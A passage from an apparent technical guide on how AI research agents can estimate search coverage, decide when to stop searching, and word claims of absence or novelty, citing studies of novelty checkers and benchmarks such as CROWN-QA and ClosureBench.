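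Kim and colleagues also showed the models incomplete sets of passages and asked what share of the full set they had. Four of the six models did worse than they would have by always answering with the average share, and all six tended to guess too high when they had almost none of the passages. For the most accurate model, a range had to extend 38 percentage points either side of the estimate to contain the true share 90% of the time. For an estimate of 50%, that range runs from 12% to 88%.

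The overlap between two searches is more informative. Suppose that two searches for shipping accidents find 30 and 24, and that 12 accidents are in both lists. The first search had therefore already found half of what the second one found. If the searches are independent, it should have found about half of all the accidents too, which makes the total

$$\frac{30\times 24}{12}=60.$$

The two lists contain $30+24-12=42$ different accidents, so about 18 are missing from both.

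Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate how many cases of a disease go unrecorded. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version that corrects for small counts. Applied to these lists, that version gives a total of about 59 accidents. Chance affects the estimate more than the correction does, and with so few accidents, the true total could plausibly be anywhere between 50 and 85.

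When the agent is looking for one particular thing, there is no overlap to count, but it can work out how many searches it needs. If the thing exists and each independent search has a 0.4 chance of finding it, the chance that $k$ searches all miss it is $0.6^k$. This is 7.8% after five searches and falls below 5% after six, to 4.7%. An agent that began with even odds that the thing exists would lower that probability to about 4.5% after six misses.

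### Why the searches are not independent

Both calculations are too optimistic if one model runs all the searches on one index. If the index has a page for only half of all shipping accidents, and each search finds an accident 80% of the time when it has a page, one search still has a 0.4 chance of finding a given accident. But six searches now miss it just over 50% of the time, because no query can find a missing page. Finding nothing would lower an even chance that the accident happened to 33%, rather than the 4.5% that six independent searches would give.

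If the same model writes both sets of queries, both will tend to find accidents described in the words it uses most, which makes the estimate from overlap too low. If this raises the overlap from 12 to 20, the formula gives a total of 36. The two lists contain 34 different accidents, so the agent would estimate that it had missed two. If the true total is still 60, it has missed 26.

*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) shows how much an index can limit an agent. In its test, agents had to find the papers that had inspired later research. The search tool's first 100 results for each question contained 70% of these papers, and the agents found almost none of the rest, even with further searches of their own. In a given run, about half of the papers did not appear in any of the agent's search results.

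Different models can also run the same searches. The twelve models in Li and colleagues' study made 815 calls to the search services, but only 44 of these were distinct. Some repetition was inevitable because the models had the same tasks, but agreement between them is still far from twelve independent checks. Kim and colleagues found that a single model soon began to repeat itself when its context contained the full history of its searches. It searched better when given only the passages it had found, without duplicates.

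A second agent that checks the report may not help either. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee et al., 2026) points out that reviewer agents often work from the same evidence as the writer. They can detect a conclusion that doesn't follow from the documents, but not a missing document.

An agent can make its searches more independent by varying how it searches. It could follow the references in a relevant paper, search an index that another organization built, use another language, or ask the user to suggest someone who might know. But searches that cover different material have the opposite problem. If one covers English newspapers and another covers German ones, they will find few of the same accidents, and the formula will give a total that is too high. An estimate from overlap is most useful when the agent states whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

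### When to stop

People who write systematic reviews, which try to collect all the research on a question, have studied for years when to stop reading search results. A database search may return thousands of abstracts. Software ranks the unread ones by how relevant they look and updates the ranking as the reviewers work.

Reviewers often stop after a fixed number of irrelevant abstracts in a row. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested this rule and 14 other methods on 81 sets of abstracts that people had already read in full. Across the settings they tried, reviewers using this rule would have found 34% of the relevant abstracts on average. The screening software often runs out of one cluster of similar papers before it reaches another, so reviewers can stop before they see the next cluster.

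Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, found no safe number of consecutive irrelevant abstracts after which to stop screening. In 35,000 simulations on five reviews, they measured the longest run of irrelevant abstracts between two relevant ones. This run averaged 2% of the abstracts in one review and 31% in another, and in a few simulations it reached 61%. An agent that stops because its last five searches found nothing new uses the same kind of rule.

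Of the methods that Repke and colleagues tested, only CMH never stopped too early. With CMH, reviewers continue until their results would be improbable if they had missed their target. When the target was 95% of the relevant abstracts, reviewers read on average a third of the abstracts that they could have skipped. (One of the researchers helped to invent CMH, but the data and code are public except for the abstracts.) Even CMH covers only the abstracts that the database search returned, so it cannot detect a paper that the search missed.

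Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that reviewers who stop screening early should report how confident they are of having found a given share of the relevant studies. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) looked at 96 reviews in which software had excluded studies automatically, and 57 of them did not even give their stopping criteria.

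A different approach is to stop when more reading would not change the user's decision. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) evaluates this approach on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. One of its rules stops the review as soon as the estimate's whole margin of error is above or below the threshold that matters to the user. When the question was whether a test gave false positives less than 10% of the time, reviewers who followed the rule would have found 31% of the relevant studies, but would have reached the same conclusion as with all of them in 97% of cases.

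This suits frequency claims but not absence claims, which a single infected courier could refute. For questions of that kind, *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, also by Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), compares the cost of the next document with what it might be worth. Their example is someone who has to decide whether to apply for a patent and is looking for an earlier invention that would rule it out. Let $b$ be the probability that such an invention exists, $p$ the chance that the next document reveals it if it does, and $V$ the gain from finding out in time. If the searcher currently intends to apply, reading the document is worth

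$$b\times p\times V.$$

With $b=0.2$, $p=0.01$ and $V=\$50{,}000$, that is $100, so a document that costs $5 to read is well worth reading. (Fletcher and Stevenson's own formula multiplies by $b$ a second time in this situation. It would value the document at $20 and stop too soon.)

### Wording the result

When the agent has stopped, it has to write a sentence that is no stronger than its search. These are possible answers to the question about couriers, with invented details apart from the Columbus accident:

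| Strength of the search | Overclaim | Bounded claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: one query, 20 results, no control | "No courier has ever caught an infection from a laboratory parcel." | "I ran one web search and none of the 20 results mentioned an infected courier. I don't know whether the search would have found one, so this tells you very little." |
| Moderate: many wordings, two indexes, a control that passed | "There are no documented cases." | "I found no case in US news or medical journals from 1990 to 2025, using 14 different wordings. The same searches found the 2003 Columbus accident. They could have missed a case that only the employer recorded." |
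| Strong: every entry in a complete register | "This has never happened." | "No, not in this country between 2010 and 2025. By law the national register lists every such infection, and I read all 312 entries. It does not cover earlier years." |

The strong version begins with "no" because the agent's search justifies that answer. If the user had asked only about that country and those years, the agent could leave out the last sentence. Replying "I could not find any, but one may exist" would be under-closure. The weak version is useful mainly as a warning not to rely on it. The agent should offer to search further if the answer matters. Developers may also want such statements in a fixed format that a program can check.

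### What caution costs

More searching takes time and money, and some of it is wasted. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents whose search tool had stopped giving useful results. After judging five results in a row useless, the agents usually kept searching; five of the seven stopped and answered on at most 7% of such questions. An agent in this position should try another source, since a sixth query to a broken tool adds almost nothing to the search's detection probability. In Pan and colleagues' test, too, Gemini 3.1 Pro found far fewer papers than GPT-5.6-Sol despite processing slightly more text.

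How much effort to put into a search depends on what the user will do with the answer. The weak search is enough for someone who is curious about couriers, as long as the report says how weak it was. A company that is about to drop a safety procedure because "no courier has ever been infected" needs a better search.

Caveats have a drawback too, because readers may skip them. More than half of the answers that Li and colleagues collected after an empty result contained some hedge. They write that "Hedging is not a fix", since it passes the problem to a user who knows less than the agent. A user who reads "there may be cases I did not find" can't tell whether the agent used the wrong filter or read a complete register.

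An inventory note listed Pant's two drafts as stale copies of published articles and put them in line for deletion. The note included a warning that nobody had independently checked an earlier conclusion, but it did not require anyone to do so. A later check of the files and their history saved the drafts. This is only one case, but it suggests that when an agent records a doubt, it should also state which action must wait until the doubt is checked. "Do not delete these until someone has opened both files" is harder to ignore than "this has not been verified", and a system can enforce it by blocking deletion until the check is done.

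## Checking a claim that an idea is new or a problem unsolved

Researchers often ask an agent whether anyone has already tried an idea. If the agent answers "nobody has done this", they may spend a year on the work, apply for a patent or announce that they were first. Some automated systems run experiments on every idea that a program judges to be new, without consulting a researcher. The claim that an idea is new probably leads people to spend more time and money than any other claim of absence an agent makes.

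The claim is also unusually hard to support, because an agent can easily overlook an earlier paper from another field that uses a different name for the idea. Wrongly calling an idea old also does damage, and this mistake is harder to notice. The researcher usually drops the idea, so nobody finds out what it would have led to, whereas someone who knows the earlier paper may correct an agent that wrongly calls an idea new.

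### The AI Scientist's check

A novelty check is a procedure for deciding whether a proposed idea already exists in the literature. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one within a system that invents machine-learning ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. A language model reads the idea and writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. It receives the top 10 results with their abstracts, then either writes another query or outputs a decision.

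The prompt instructs the model to be a harsh critic and to call an idea novel if it has found no significantly overlapping paper "after sufficient searching", but does not define "sufficient". It also advises that a query works best when the model can recall a paper's exact title or author names. That helps the model retrieve papers it remembers, but a novelty check mostly needs to find unfamiliar ones.

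Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tried the system on algorithms that recommend films. They supplied two ideas and the system generated ten more. The check labeled all 12 novel, although several were well known. One was micro-batching, an established way of training a model on small portions of data. Another was e-fold cross-validation, a recent method for testing models with less computation. Semantic Scholar had papers on it under exactly that name, so a gap in the index does not explain the error. Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on matching keywords. (In earlier trials the check had rejected some ideas, so it did not always answer "novel".)

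The model can also use up its ten rounds without deciding, and the system then treats the idea as novel or not novel even though the search is unfinished. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, report that it defaulted to novel. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, report that it defaulted to not novel. The later account is probably right, at least for the version Liu and colleagues ran, because they ran the check itself, while Shahid and colleagues tested only its prompt.

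CoI-Agent, another system for generating research ideas, accepts an idea as novel by default when its search returns nothing, according to Liu and colleagues. This is plainly over-closure, because a broken search tool would make every idea look new.

### Ten "open" problems with published solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which fellow mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers that other mathematicians had already published. Bloom's site listed all ten problems as open, but Bloom objected that "open" meant only that he personally did not know of a paper that solved the problem. Weil deleted the post.

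GPT-5's searches had found ten papers that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed, and each was a positive finding that anyone could check. The mistake was to read the list under the closed-world assumption, as though a solution Bloom had not recorded did not exist.

An "open" label is stronger evidence that a problem is unsolved when the people using it would probably have heard of a solution. If somebody had settled P versus NP, nearly every mathematician would have heard within days, so the general belief that it is open is strong evidence that it is. But few people have worked on some of Erdős's problems, and a solution may appear as a minor result in a paper that never mentions him. One person could easily miss it, so the fact that they haven't heard of a solution is only weak evidence that none exists.

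Bloom now warns readers on his site that "open" reflects his current belief and that papers he has not seen may already contain a solution. He asks them to search the literature before putting much effort into a problem, and to post anything they find in the comments. The mathematician Terence Tao and other volunteers keep a public record of what AI has contributed to the problems. It separates AI solutions for which someone later found an earlier proof from those for which nobody has. Some entries have a proof checked by the software Lean, which shows that the proof is correct but not that it is the first.

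### An audit with disguised papers

Liu and colleagues compared seven existing novelty checks with their own, CLAIMNOV. To include some ideas that were certainly old, they had a language model rewrite each of 95 machine-learning papers from 2026 four times as a new proposal, which gave 380 disguised papers. The lightest version changed little except "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest started from a different problem, renamed the method and left out the numbers.

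Each check compared a disguised paper with a pool of up to 20 papers. The pool included the original, so the check should have rejected the disguised paper. All the language-model checks used Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training ended before the originals appeared, so it could not recognize them from memory. Liu and colleagues then removed the original from each pool and ran the checks again. A check that had rejected a disguised paper because of the original should now have passed it.

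Liu and colleagues also needed new ideas. A model generated 3,000 ideas from 30 papers, and a second model compared each idea with the most similar earlier and later work. They kept 400 ideas for which the second model found at least one contribution in later papers and none in earlier ones. They call these later-realized ideas, and a good check should judge them to be new.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected and original named | Still rejected without the original (of 380) | Later-realized ideas rejected |
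|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 292 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 362 | 31 | 3.8% |
| Si et al. | 380 | 379 | 359 | 96.0% |
| CLAIMNOV | 367 | 366 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check in the third row comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study of research ideas written by language models. It picks the five papers most similar to an idea and rejects the idea if any of them has the same problem and the same approach. It rejected nearly all of the later-realized ideas, and 94% of the disguised papers even without the original, so it looks perfect only when judged by the disguised papers alone.

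Four of the seven existing checks were too strict, rejecting at least 39% of the ideas that were later realized. ScholarEval, which scores an idea against earlier papers, was too lenient and rejected nothing under the rule that Liu and colleagues set for it. A check that compares keywords caught most of the ideas with the lightest disguises but none of the others.

How much harm suspicion does depends on whose idea it is. Discarding a good idea does little harm when a system can generate another for a few cents, but a doctoral student who asks about her own idea may lose a thesis topic.

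The labels for the new ideas are unreliable. Human annotators compared 45 of these ideas with earlier abstracts and confirmed only 28 as new. Liu and colleagues had picked 20 of the 45 because of signs that they might be difficult. After adjusting for this, they estimate that about 60% of the 400 ideas were new, so some of the apparent false alarms were correct rejections. Of the 28 confirmed ideas, AI Scientist v1 still rejected 11, the Si et al. check 24, CLAIMNOV two, and CoI-Agent none.

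CLAIMNOV also rejected none of the 17 ideas that the annotators judged to be already done. It rejected 18% of a separate set of 407 generated ideas that a model had matched to an earlier paper, while the same judge, given the eight nearest abstracts, rejected 55%. These matches are unreliable too, since annotators agreed with only 9 of the 15 they checked. CLAIMNOV seems very good at recognizing a rewritten paper and much less good at recognizing an idea that is old in a looser sense. Its false-alarm rate may be low partly because it tends not to reject ideas, whether new or old.

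### When the search misses the paper

With the originals removed from the pool, CLAIMNOV judged 362 of the 380 disguised papers novel. That was correct for the pool, but each was a copy of a published paper. An agent that searches the whole literature and misses the original can make the same mistake, and a better judge wouldn't prevent it.

Let $r$ be the chance that the search finds the original. If CLAIMNOV performed as it did in the audit, the share of copied ideas that it would call novel is

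$$r\times\frac{13}{380}+(1-r)\times\frac{362}{380}.$$

With $r=0.95$ this is 8%. With $r=0.65$, the share of relevant papers that the best model found in the ScholarQuest test, it is 36%. The closest paper may be easier to find than a typical relevant one, so the true figure could be lower. We can't get that figure from the audit because Liu and colleagues replaced each system's own search engine with a ranking of the papers in the pool. They acknowledge that they can learn little about retrieval this way.

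CLAIMNOV caught 35 of the 40 most heavily disguised papers with pools of 20 papers, but only 28 when the pools grew to about 200. An open search covers many millions. AI Scientist v1 rejected every disguised paper in the audit but none of the 12 ideas in Beel and colleagues' test, where it had to find the relevant papers itself. That test also used an older model and different ideas, so the need to search may not explain the whole difference. Still, a good score on a fixed pool is weak evidence that a check works in an open search.

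Some researchers define novelty relative to the papers retrieved. Shahid and colleagues count an idea as novel if it differs from all the *retrieved* papers in at least one main respect, such as its purpose or mechanism, or combines these in a new way. In the first round, they let experts judge more freely, and the experts drew on their own knowledge because the top papers were often not enough. In the second, Shahid and colleagues told them to use only the papers supplied and offered two categories instead of three. Agreement rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the question had changed to whether a short list of papers contained the idea.

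### Why more searching helped so little

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that being able to search did not greatly improve novelty judges. They selected papers submitted to a 2026 conference whose reviewers agreed about their originality. Papers that reviewers praised as original and rated highly counted as novel, and papers with the opposite reviews counted as less novel. In a second set, ideas generated by a language model replaced the less novel papers. Six models then judged the ideas, either one at a time or in pairs.

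Giving a judge model five abstracts of related work raised its score by at most 16 percentage points, and for some models it made no clear difference. Sternlicht and colleagues then let a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, search the web without a limit on searches, and it scored 0.78 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher with five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost.

To find out why, Sternlicht and colleagues read 10 cases in which the abstracts had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In one case, the judge had rated a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another, the judge had correctly described an idea as a broad composition of known components, but after reading the abstracts it said the idea seemed novel relative to them. The judge had relied on a convenience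 sample of five abstracts over its wider knowledge. These cases suggest how retrieval can do harm, but they can't show how often it does, because they were chosen for having gone wrong.

The labels offer another possible explanation, because they record whether reviewers admired a paper's originality. The standard prompt also told judges not to give credit for trivial innovation, so an idea can be absent from every earlier paper and still fail that test. Searching can show that nobody has combined two methods, but not whether the combination is interesting. The comparison also changed the model, so it doesn't isolate the value of unlimited searching. Liu and colleagues' audit is more relevant to the factual question of whether somebody has done the work. In that audit, the presence of a single paper changed most of CLAIMNOV's verdicts.

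Sternlicht and colleagues also found that verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When they deleted a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs in the set with generated ideas. The two verdicts on a pair can't both be right, so errors in the labels don't explain these changes. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) found that models gave reasons much like those of human reviewers but reached significantly different verdicts, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that a verdict is right.

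### Comparing one claim at a time

Most good papers contain some old parts, so a single verdict on a whole proposal doesn't show which parts are new. CLAIMNOV first uses a small model to extract one to four claims from the proposal, each about a problem, a method, a resource or a result. For each claim, it finds the most similar claims of the same type in the pool. The small model rates how fully each of these covers the proposal's claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully). A stronger model then reads all the ratings and the abstracts and decides whether any single paper does substantially what the proposal describes.

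The system also computes a novelty score for each claim. It rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and sorts them from highest to lowest, as $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_k$. The score is

$$1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 0.5^{\,i-1}e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 0.5^{\,i-1}}.$$

Suppose one earlier claim covers the new one completely and nine others are unrelated. The score is then about 0.5, which makes the new claim look half new, although one paper is enough to refute "nobody has done this". Any average has this problem. CLAIMNOV partly avoids it because its final judge receives the individual matches. Liu and colleagues found no good threshold for turning the score into a verdict.

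Comparing claims did help. When the final judge was given the nearest abstracts instead, it rejected 11.8% of the later-realized ideas, up from 1.5%. The researchers also inserted one known contribution into each of 100 later-realized ideas. A check should still pass these ideas, and CLAIMNOV passed 91, CoI-Agent 76, AI Scientist v1 18 and the Si et al. check none. But when the researchers changed CLAIMNOV to reject any proposal whose central claim an earlier paper had established, it rejected 56.8% of the later-realized ideas. An agent should therefore report which claims are old without rejecting the whole idea because of one old claim.

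A claim the model fails to extract is never checked. Of 37 papers whose reviewers had said the problem was not new, CLAIMNOV extracted a claim about the problem from only 19.

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to finished papers and compares full texts, which can reveal overlaps that abstracts leave out. The system extracts up to three contributions from a paper, searches for each in three wordings, and compares each with up to 10 earlier papers, quoting the passages that support its judgment. In one example, filtering reduced 2,328 search results to 73 papers. One filtering step keeps only papers that the search engine marks as a perfect match, so an earlier paper marked as a partial match is never compared. That step usually removes 70–80% of the results for the paper's main topic. Zhang and colleagues have run the system on more than 500 conference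 submissions and say it seems to find related papers that authors overlooked. This is useful to a reviewer, but it doesn't show how many papers the system missed.

### Assuming that somebody has done it

A skeptical literature agent assumes the idea is already known and has the task of finding the paper. This should help keep it from stopping early, because finding nothing means the task isn't finished.

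Assuming that an earlier paper exists also helps the agent write better queries. The agent can write the abstract that paper would have had, list the fields that might have published it, and translate the idea into each field's vocabulary. For e-fold cross-validation, it might search for "adaptive number of folds" or "stopping cross-validation early" as well as the name.

An agent told to find a match may accept a poor one and reject good ideas, as happened under the Si et al. check. The agent should use the assumption that a match exists to guide its search, but not to reach its verdict. Before it calls an idea known, it should name the paper and quote the passage that describes the same problem and approach. In the audit, AI Scientist v1 would have failed this requirement for 88 of its 380 correct rejections because it did not name the original. The agent also needs a search limit set in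 advance, or it will never be allowed to report that it found nothing.

### Statuses that describe the evidence

"Novel" and "not novel" leave no place for an idea that the agent has barely checked. Adding a middle category such as "moderately novel" may not help, because Shahid and colleagues' experts disagreed about where it began. It is easier to agree on what a search found. An agent could choose from these statuses:

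| Status | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Already done | A named paper with the same problem and approach |
| Partly done | Named papers for the old claims, and a list of the claims it could not find |
| Not found | A search with stated limits that also found a comparable known paper |
| Undecided | Nothing more, because the search failed, ran out of rounds or missed the known paper |
| Believed open by specialists | Recent statements from people who would probably have heard of a solution |

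In this scheme, an AI Scientist would report "undecided" if it ran out of rounds, as would CoI-Agent if its search came back empty. Most of Bloom's ten problems would probably also have been "undecided" until somebody searched for them.

### A novelty statement rewritten to match its search

Suppose a user wants to use couriers' tracking data to estimate how often pathogen shipments leak, and the agent has written, "No one has used tracking data to study leaks from pathogen shipments." The details that follow are invented.

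The agent splits the idea into its claims. It finds two studies that estimated how often such parcels leak, both from questionnaires, and one that used tracking data to detect damaged vaccine deliveries. Both halves of the idea are therefore old. Only the combination might be new, and the agent's 24 searches did not find it. The user had supplied a little-cited paper on damaged parcels as a positive control, and the same searches did find that. The agent can now write:

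"Part of this has been done. Two studies have used questionnaires to estimate how often pathogen shipments leak, and one has used tracking data to detect damaged vaccine deliveries. I found no study that uses tracking data to estimate pathogen leaks. I ran 24 searches in English on PubMed and Google Scholar, covering work up to 1 December 2026, and the results included your test paper. I could not access couriers' internal reports, and I probably missed work in other languages."

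This version drops the words "no one", but the user learns from it which studies to read and which part of the project may be original. If the user plans to claim in print that the study is the first of its kind, the agent should also suggest asking a courier's safety department whether it has already done the analysis.

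## Testing whether a model knows when absence justifies a "no"

A model that always answers "unknown" will never claim an absence it can't justify, but it isn't useful. To test whether a model understands coverage, researchers need some questions where "no" is right and others where "unknown" is right, differing only in the source's coverage. In August 2026, Min and colleagues, who showed the same conference titles under three descriptions of their source, built a test called CROWN-QA entirely from such questions.

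### Pairs that differ only in coverage

The core of CROWN-QA is 2,500 pairs of short items. Both items in a pair ask the same question and list the same facts, which never include the thing asked about. The model must answer either "unknown" or "certified negative", which means that the evidence justifies a "no".

In one pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025, an invented conference, published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans". Both items list the same three titles, such as "Reliable Evaluation for Planning Agents", and none contains the phrase. In one item the titles come from the "master index" for the proceedings, which should include every paper, so the right answer is "no". In the other they come from the "highlights digest", which leaves papers out, so the right answer is "unknown".

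Half of the pairs contrast a complete source with a partial one, as here. The other half contrast a complete source with one that is complete for the wrong scope, such as an index of the main track when the question covers every track. Min and colleagues also varied how the text conveys coverage. Some items include an explicit statement ("this is the complete list") or a paraphrase of one, and others only name a type of source. Another group mentions a complete source without establishing that the listed facts came from it.

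The over-closure rate is the share of "unknown" items that the model answers "no", and the under-closure rate is the share of "no" items that it answers "unknown". Min and colleagues also count the pairs in which both answers are right. Three ways of answering without reading the source show why that count matters:

| Policy | Over-closure | Under-closure | Single answers right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
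| Always "no" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "unknown" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A developer who measured only over-closure would give the model that always answers "unknown" a perfect score.

### How three small models did

Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B with seven prompts. Each cell below gives the over-closure rate, the under-closure rate and the share of pairs the model got right, in percent.

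| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 37 / 22 / 43 | 41 / 12 / 48 | 76 / 1 / 23 |
| Rule stated | 27 / 13 / 60 | 13 / 20 / 67 | 45 / 5 / 51 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 / 68 | 12 / 8 / 80 | 25 / 5 / 71 |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13 / 31 / 57 | 12 / 22 / 66 | 31 / 7 / 62 |
| Rule, with a second look | 9 / 42 / 49 | 17 / 13 / 70 | 52 / 2 / 47 |
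| Written coverage statement | 20 / 14 / 66 | 13 / 11 / 76 | 56 / 2 / 43 |
| Coverage statement, with reasoning | 25 / 4 / 72 | 18 / 7 / 76 | 40 / 2 / 58 |

With the default prompt, all three models over-closed more than they under-closed, and Gemma got slightly fewer pairs right than random guessing would. That prompt does not explain the two labels, so some of these errors may come from models guessing what "certified negative" means. The second prompt removes this ambiguity by stating that "no" requires evidence complete for the exact scope of the question.

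Combining a stated rule with step-by-step reasoning raised the share of pairs right by at least 25 percentage points for every model. Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly exchanges one error for the other, which understates this gain but fairly describes what caution did to Qwen. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure, and it got fewer pairs right.

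The rule with reasoning hardly helped when only the type of source indicated the coverage. The models got 6% to 15% of these complete-and-partial pairs right, compared with 0% to 13% under the default prompt. With the same rule and reasoning, they got 95% to 100% of pairs right when the text stated or paraphrased the coverage. When they had to infer coverage from the type of source, they usually recognized that a master index is complete, but they treated a digest as complete too. No model answered more than 28% of these implicitly partial items correctly under the default prompt, the stated rule, the rule with reasoning or the coverage statement. The second look raised Qwen to 58% on them, but its score on the matching complete items fell to 54%.

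Min and colleagues derived the answer key from how they generated the items, not from people's answers. Some of the source names are ambiguous, since an "activity feed" might well list every event. But the models did about as badly with the "highlights digest", which plainly leaves things out, so ambiguous names can't be the main cause of their errors. This weakness matters for research agents because they are seldom told what their search results omit.

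### Asking the model to describe the coverage

The written coverage statement has three fields. The model describes the scope of the question, describes what the evidence covers and how completely, and marks whether the evidence covers the whole question. Only the last field is scored. Min and colleagues used the other two to find the first mistake behind each wrong answer.

The first faulty field was most often the description of the evidence, in 50% of Qwen's wrong answers, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's. In the conference example, a model might describe the digest as "a complete list of MLConf 2025 titles" and then conclude that no paper had the phrase, which follows from that description. In 26% of Qwen's wrong answers and 31% of Haiku's, both descriptions were adequate but the conclusion did not follow from them.

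The model's entries in these fields may not reflect how it reached its answer. They are still useful because, unlike a bare "no", they let a user compare "a complete list" with the words "highlights digest" and see the error.

### Real documents

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of items made from real conference proceedings and drug labels. In one set, the question is whether the Warnings and Precautions section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model receives either the whole section, one numbered subsection, or the label's Highlights, which include a statement that they omit some of the information needed to use the drug. The phrase appears in none of them, so the correct answer is "no" for the whole section and "unknown" for the other two.

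With the rule and reasoning, all three models answered at least 85% of the drug-label items correctly in every version. The proceedings questions were harder. Each covered two collections of papers and supplied the full title list of both, the full list of one, or a selection from both. Haiku was right on 100% of the questions with both full lists, 98% of those with one full list and 28% of those with selections. On the selections, Gemma was right only 3% of the time and Qwen 67%, rising to 92% when Qwen wrote a coverage statement. Haiku and Gemma were as poor at recognizing partial lists in real documents as in invented ones, but Qwen was much better.

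With the rule alone, Qwen answered "unknown" to every proceedings item and Gemma answered "no" to almost every one. Because the correct answer is "unknown" in two of the three versions, Qwen would score 67% and Gemma 33% on a plain count of right answers, although neither had distinguished the sources.

### Evidence on stronger models

These models are small, and their error rates should not be extended to larger ones. The closest test of larger models is ClosureBench. Belardinelli and colleagues used it to test six models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each of its 320 scenarios comes in three versions that differ only in the rule for missing facts. The prompt tells the model to treat every missing fact as unknown, every missing fact as false, or only missing facts of listed types as false.

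The rule affects the answer in 192 of the scenarios. The other 128 are controls, in which the facts settle the question under any rule. A model that treated every missing fact as unknown would get all 384 control items right, plus 192 items under the first rule and 96 under the third. It would score 70% (672 of 960) without getting all three versions right in any of the 192 scenarios.

Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right in 99% of those scenarios, Mistral Medium 3.5 in 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 77%. Mistral and DeepSeek erred in the opposite direction from the small models in CROWN-QA. Under the third rule, they never treated a fact as false when they should have left it open, but they answered "false" for only 57% and 62% of the missing facts that the rule made false. When they had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, they asked for more information in over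 a fifth of the cases where a missing fact already justified a denial.

The direction of error can also change with the format. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash made no over-closure errors under the third rule either. But when Belardinelli and colleagues divided the facts between a complete source and a partial one, the model answered "false" 30% of the time for facts missing from a source that was still open.

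ClosureBench measures whether a model can apply a coverage rule it has been given, not whether it would notice that a digest is partial, which was the main difficulty for the small models. *Search Engines Never Say No* offers limited evidence about newer models. In its test, passages that answered certain questions were removed from an index, and the search tool then reported that it had found nothing reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer, while Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. The larger models evidently did not treat the failed search as conclusive. But the questions asked for facts, so the result doesn't show how often these models would wrongly claim that something does not exist.

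### What two labels hide

An incomplete source can still make an absence very likely. Suppose a list contains 95% of a conference's papers, with the missing ones left out at random, and a user asks whether a particular paper appeared there. If the chance that it appeared was 50% before checking the list, it falls to about 5% once the paper turns out not to be on it. CROWN-QA's answer key would still mark "no" wrong and "unknown" right.

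A "certified negative" requires evidence that settles the matter, and 95% coverage doesn't settle it. This reply is correct but does little for a user who wants to know that the paper probably did not appear. A better reply is that CROWN-QA's implicitly partial sources come with no coverage figure. A highlights digest might contain 5% of the papers or 60%, so nobody could calculate that a paper's absence was 95% certain. A sensible reader would also be less sure of the absence after reading a digest than after reading a master index, and a model that gives the same answer for both has not shown that it registered the difference.

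It might have registered it, though. A model that was 99% sure of an absence from the index and 80% sure from the digest could answer "no" to both, and two labels would hide the gap. To see it, a tester can ask for a probability. In a graded version of the test, each item would state how likely the thing was beforehand and how much the source covers, and the tester would calculate the right answer:

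| Chance that the source would list the thing if it existed | Right answer if the chance was 50% beforehand | Right answer if it was 10% beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The score could be the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one. A model that answered 5% to every item would do well on one or two, but it would be 45 points too low on the item where the source covers nothing and the prior probability was 50%.

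Some items should separate a source's overall coverage from the chance of finding the thing in question. For example, a register that lists 95% of laboratory accidents and omits only those in transit is useless for deciding whether a parcel leaked in transit. The model should leave its earlier probability of a leak unchanged. If it multiplies by 0.05, it has wrongly used the register's overall miss rate.

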